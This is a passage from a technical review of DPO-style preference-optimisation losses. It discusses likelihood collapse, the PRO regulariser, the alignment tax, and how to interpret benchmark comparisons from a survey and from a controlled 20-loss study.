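$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m-\beta\lambda\max(0,\,-h_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is zero for log-ratios of +2 and −3. For −4 and −9, it is 0.1 times 4 when $\lambda$ is 1, which cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.644. The penalty discourages collapse but does not rule it out, because training could bring the loss back to 0.474 by lowering the rejected response's log-ratio from −9 to −13, without making the chosen response any more likely. If $\lambda$ were 10, that log-ratio would have to fall to −49.

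Llama 3's developers instead added an SFT term for the chosen response. Anchored preference optimization (APO) has two versions. One raises the chosen response's probability, and the other deliberately lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more. Lowering both makes sense if the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the collapse. According to the survey, Feng and colleagues showed that the DPO loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a single training step, a response gains probability only if it wins comparisons more often than the model's implicit rewards predict. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons would lose probability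 if the model predicted 70%.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute the problem to the loss itself. They split it into an "optimizer", which favors preferred responses, and a "regularizer", which holds the policy near the reference model. For one pair, the split amounts to

$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + R(m) + \log 2$$

where $R(m)$ is the KL divergence between an even coin toss and a toss that comes up heads with probability $\sigma(m)$. It is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. In the theoretical version of the loss, the regularizer compares every possible response with every other. Standard DPO computes it only for labeled pairs, and so cannot detect that both responses in a pair have become less likely relative to everything else.

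Guo, Li and Chen prove that the full regularizer would solve the problem, provided an optimal policy exists. All unlabeled responses would then have the same probability ratio to the reference model. Preferred responses would have a higher ratio and dispreferred ones a lower ratio. These ratios average 1 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so in a dataset of one pair, the chosen response would have to become more likely than it was at the start.

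The full regularizer is impossible to compute, so they approximate it by treating all unlabeled responses as a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so computing it requires no extra sampling. For responses of realistic length, that probability is almost exactly 1 under both models, so the hyper response has a log-ratio close to zero. Comparing a labeled response with it therefore penalizes any large change in the labeled response's own probability. With beta at 0.1, $R$ is 0.005 for a log-ratio of +2 and 0.011 for −3, but 0.020 for −4 and 0.098 for −9.

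The resulting method, PRO, shares its acronym with preference ranking optimization, an older method in the survey. The newer PRO also accepts single ratings and numerical scores. Guo, Li and Chen report results equal to or better than DPO's, and the method still performed well with 100 undesirable examples for every desirable one.

### Alignment tax

Meng and colleagues found the clearest losses of general ability on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. DPO reduced accuracy from 46.3% to 38.7% on LLaMA-3-Base and from 68.7% to 49.8% on LLaMA-3-Instruct. But general knowledge barely changed, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose by as much as 16 points with some methods.

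Likelihood collapse may explain some of the damage. In math, a single token can separate a right answer from a wrong one, so lowering the probability of the wrong answer can easily affect the right one too. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO held up better because it includes an SFT loss. That fits the results on the two Base models, where ORPO improved GSM8K accuracy, but on the two Instruct models ORPO reduced accuracy by about 4 points. Meng and colleagues also mention the training data, hyperparameters and mismatched chat templates as possible causes.

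Li's later study of small models, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), found almost no tax. Li trained 1.5B models on GSM8K math problems and tested them on three general reasoning benchmarks. Every method's average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's 59.3%. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, saw losses in math after training on general instructions. The size of the tax therefore seems to depend on the training data and the abilities tested.

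Most of the remedies in the survey combine models. PAFT, for example, applies SFT and DPO separately to the same pretrained model and then averages the resulting parameters.

### The survey's experiment

Shunyu Liu and colleagues compare nine methods with the SFT models that training starts from. The survey treats two of the nine, the ranking methods RRHF and SLiC-HF, as alternatives to DPO, not as variants of it. The experiments use Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, each in a Base and an Instruct form, and follow the setup of Meng and colleagues. The Base models receive SFT on the UltraChat dataset and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The Instruct models are already instruction-tuned, so their preference pairs consist of their own responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

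Six benchmarks supply the scores: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MUSR (multistep reasoning), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (biology, physics and chemistry) and MMLU-Pro (language understanding). The averages are:

| Method | Mistral Base | LLaMA Base | Mistral Instruct | LLaMA Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.4 | 31.9 | **34.9** | 38.6 |
| RRHF | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | **38.7** |
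| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | **35.1** | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| CPO (contrastive) | 26.4 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | **31.6** | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| R-DPO | 26.0 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

The survey's text does not match these results. Shunyu Liu and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average on both Base models, but on LLaMA-Base it comes fourth, behind SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO. They also say ORPO has the best results on IFEval, BBH and MATH. This is true for Mistral-Base, but on LLaMA-Base SLiC-HF leads on IFEval and BBH, and KTO leads on MATH.

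Even ORPO's large lead over KTO on Mistral-Base comes mostly from one benchmark, IFEval. ORPO is 17.5 points ahead when scores are summed over the six benchmarks, and IFEval accounts for 15.5 of those points. Without IFEval, ORPO would average 32.2 and KTO 31.8.

ORPO may also have had a different starting point. The SFT model scores 3.4 on IFEval, the other eight methods score between 8.0 and 12.9, and ORPO scores 28.4. Meng and colleagues state that they started ORPO from the same SFT checkpoints as the other methods, but the model listed with their code for this setup is KAIST AI's *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*. KAIST AI built that model directly from the original Mistral model, without an SFT stage, using a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Shunyu Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used it. If they did, ORPO's lead could come from skipping the UltraChat stage instead of from its loss.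 In that case, their scoring must also differ from KAIST AI's, since KAIST AI reports IFEval scores for the model of 53% by whole prompt and 64% by single instruction.

Preference training hardly helps the Instruct models. The original Mistral-Instruct beats the versions trained with each of the nine methods. On LLaMA-Instruct, the best method, RRHF, gains 0.1 points. ORPO has the lowest average on Mistral-Instruct and ties with KTO for the lowest on LLaMA-Instruct.

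None of the six benchmarks measures which response people prefer, so these results do not show that preference training failed. In Meng and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3-Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 40.3%, and SimPO raised it to 44.7%. In the survey's experiment, DPO lowered the same model's benchmark average from 38.6 to 38.2, and SimPO lowered it to 37.8. Apart from IFEval, the benchmarks measure the alignment tax more than alignment, and adding chat win rates would have shown both sides of the trade-off.

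The experiment also lacks repeated runs and error bars, so readers cannot tell whether most of the differences are real. GPQA, for instance, has about 450 questions, which gives a score near 30% a standard error of about 2 points. The comparison also omits DPO-Positive and has no reinforcement learning baseline. All nine methods are offline, although the survey presents online learning as a remedy for distribution shift.

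### A controlled comparison of 20 losses

Li fills some of these gaps by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with 20 losses, including standard DPO, and running each one five times. The data, optimizer and learning rate were the same throughout. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and the test measured accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. Li also used some of the methods to train a 7B model with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

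| Method | Accuracy at 1.5B | Standard deviation at 1.5B | Accuracy at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | not tested |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | not tested |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | 81.4% |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | 85.8% |

After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO at 1.5B, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes performance by about 1 percentage point and that developers can safely use standard DPO.

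The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant after the correction, so the test could detect only very large differences. A software error also gave 12 of the 20 variants identical final losses in all five runs, so their runs were not independent. Li fixed the error and retrained five methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% (standard deviation 0.2) and DPO 49.1% (0.6), a larger difference than Li's estimate of 1 point suggests. SFT alone scored 54.4%, so ORPO's good result may come more from its SFT term than from its preference term.

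SimPO probably did poorly because of its settings. Li used a beta of 0.1, far below SimPO's usual 2.0 to 2.5, and a target margin of 0.5. With these values, the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses would have to differ by 5 to reach the target, compared with at most 0.8 at the settings Meng and colleagues used.

SimPO nevertheless came first at 7B with the same settings. Much of its lead, like ORPO's in the survey, came from following instructions about answer format. Li's main score counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. With a more lenient score that accepts other formats, SimPO's lead over SFT falls from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

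Li tested only one model family, mainly on math, and did not include R-DPO's length penalty (the "RDPO" on the list is a different method). Developers of new models still run such comparisons themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes separate searches over learning rate, beta and batch size for offline, length-normalized and online DPO. According to the report, its scores are comparable only within a single table because the checkpoints and evaluation suite changed between experiments.
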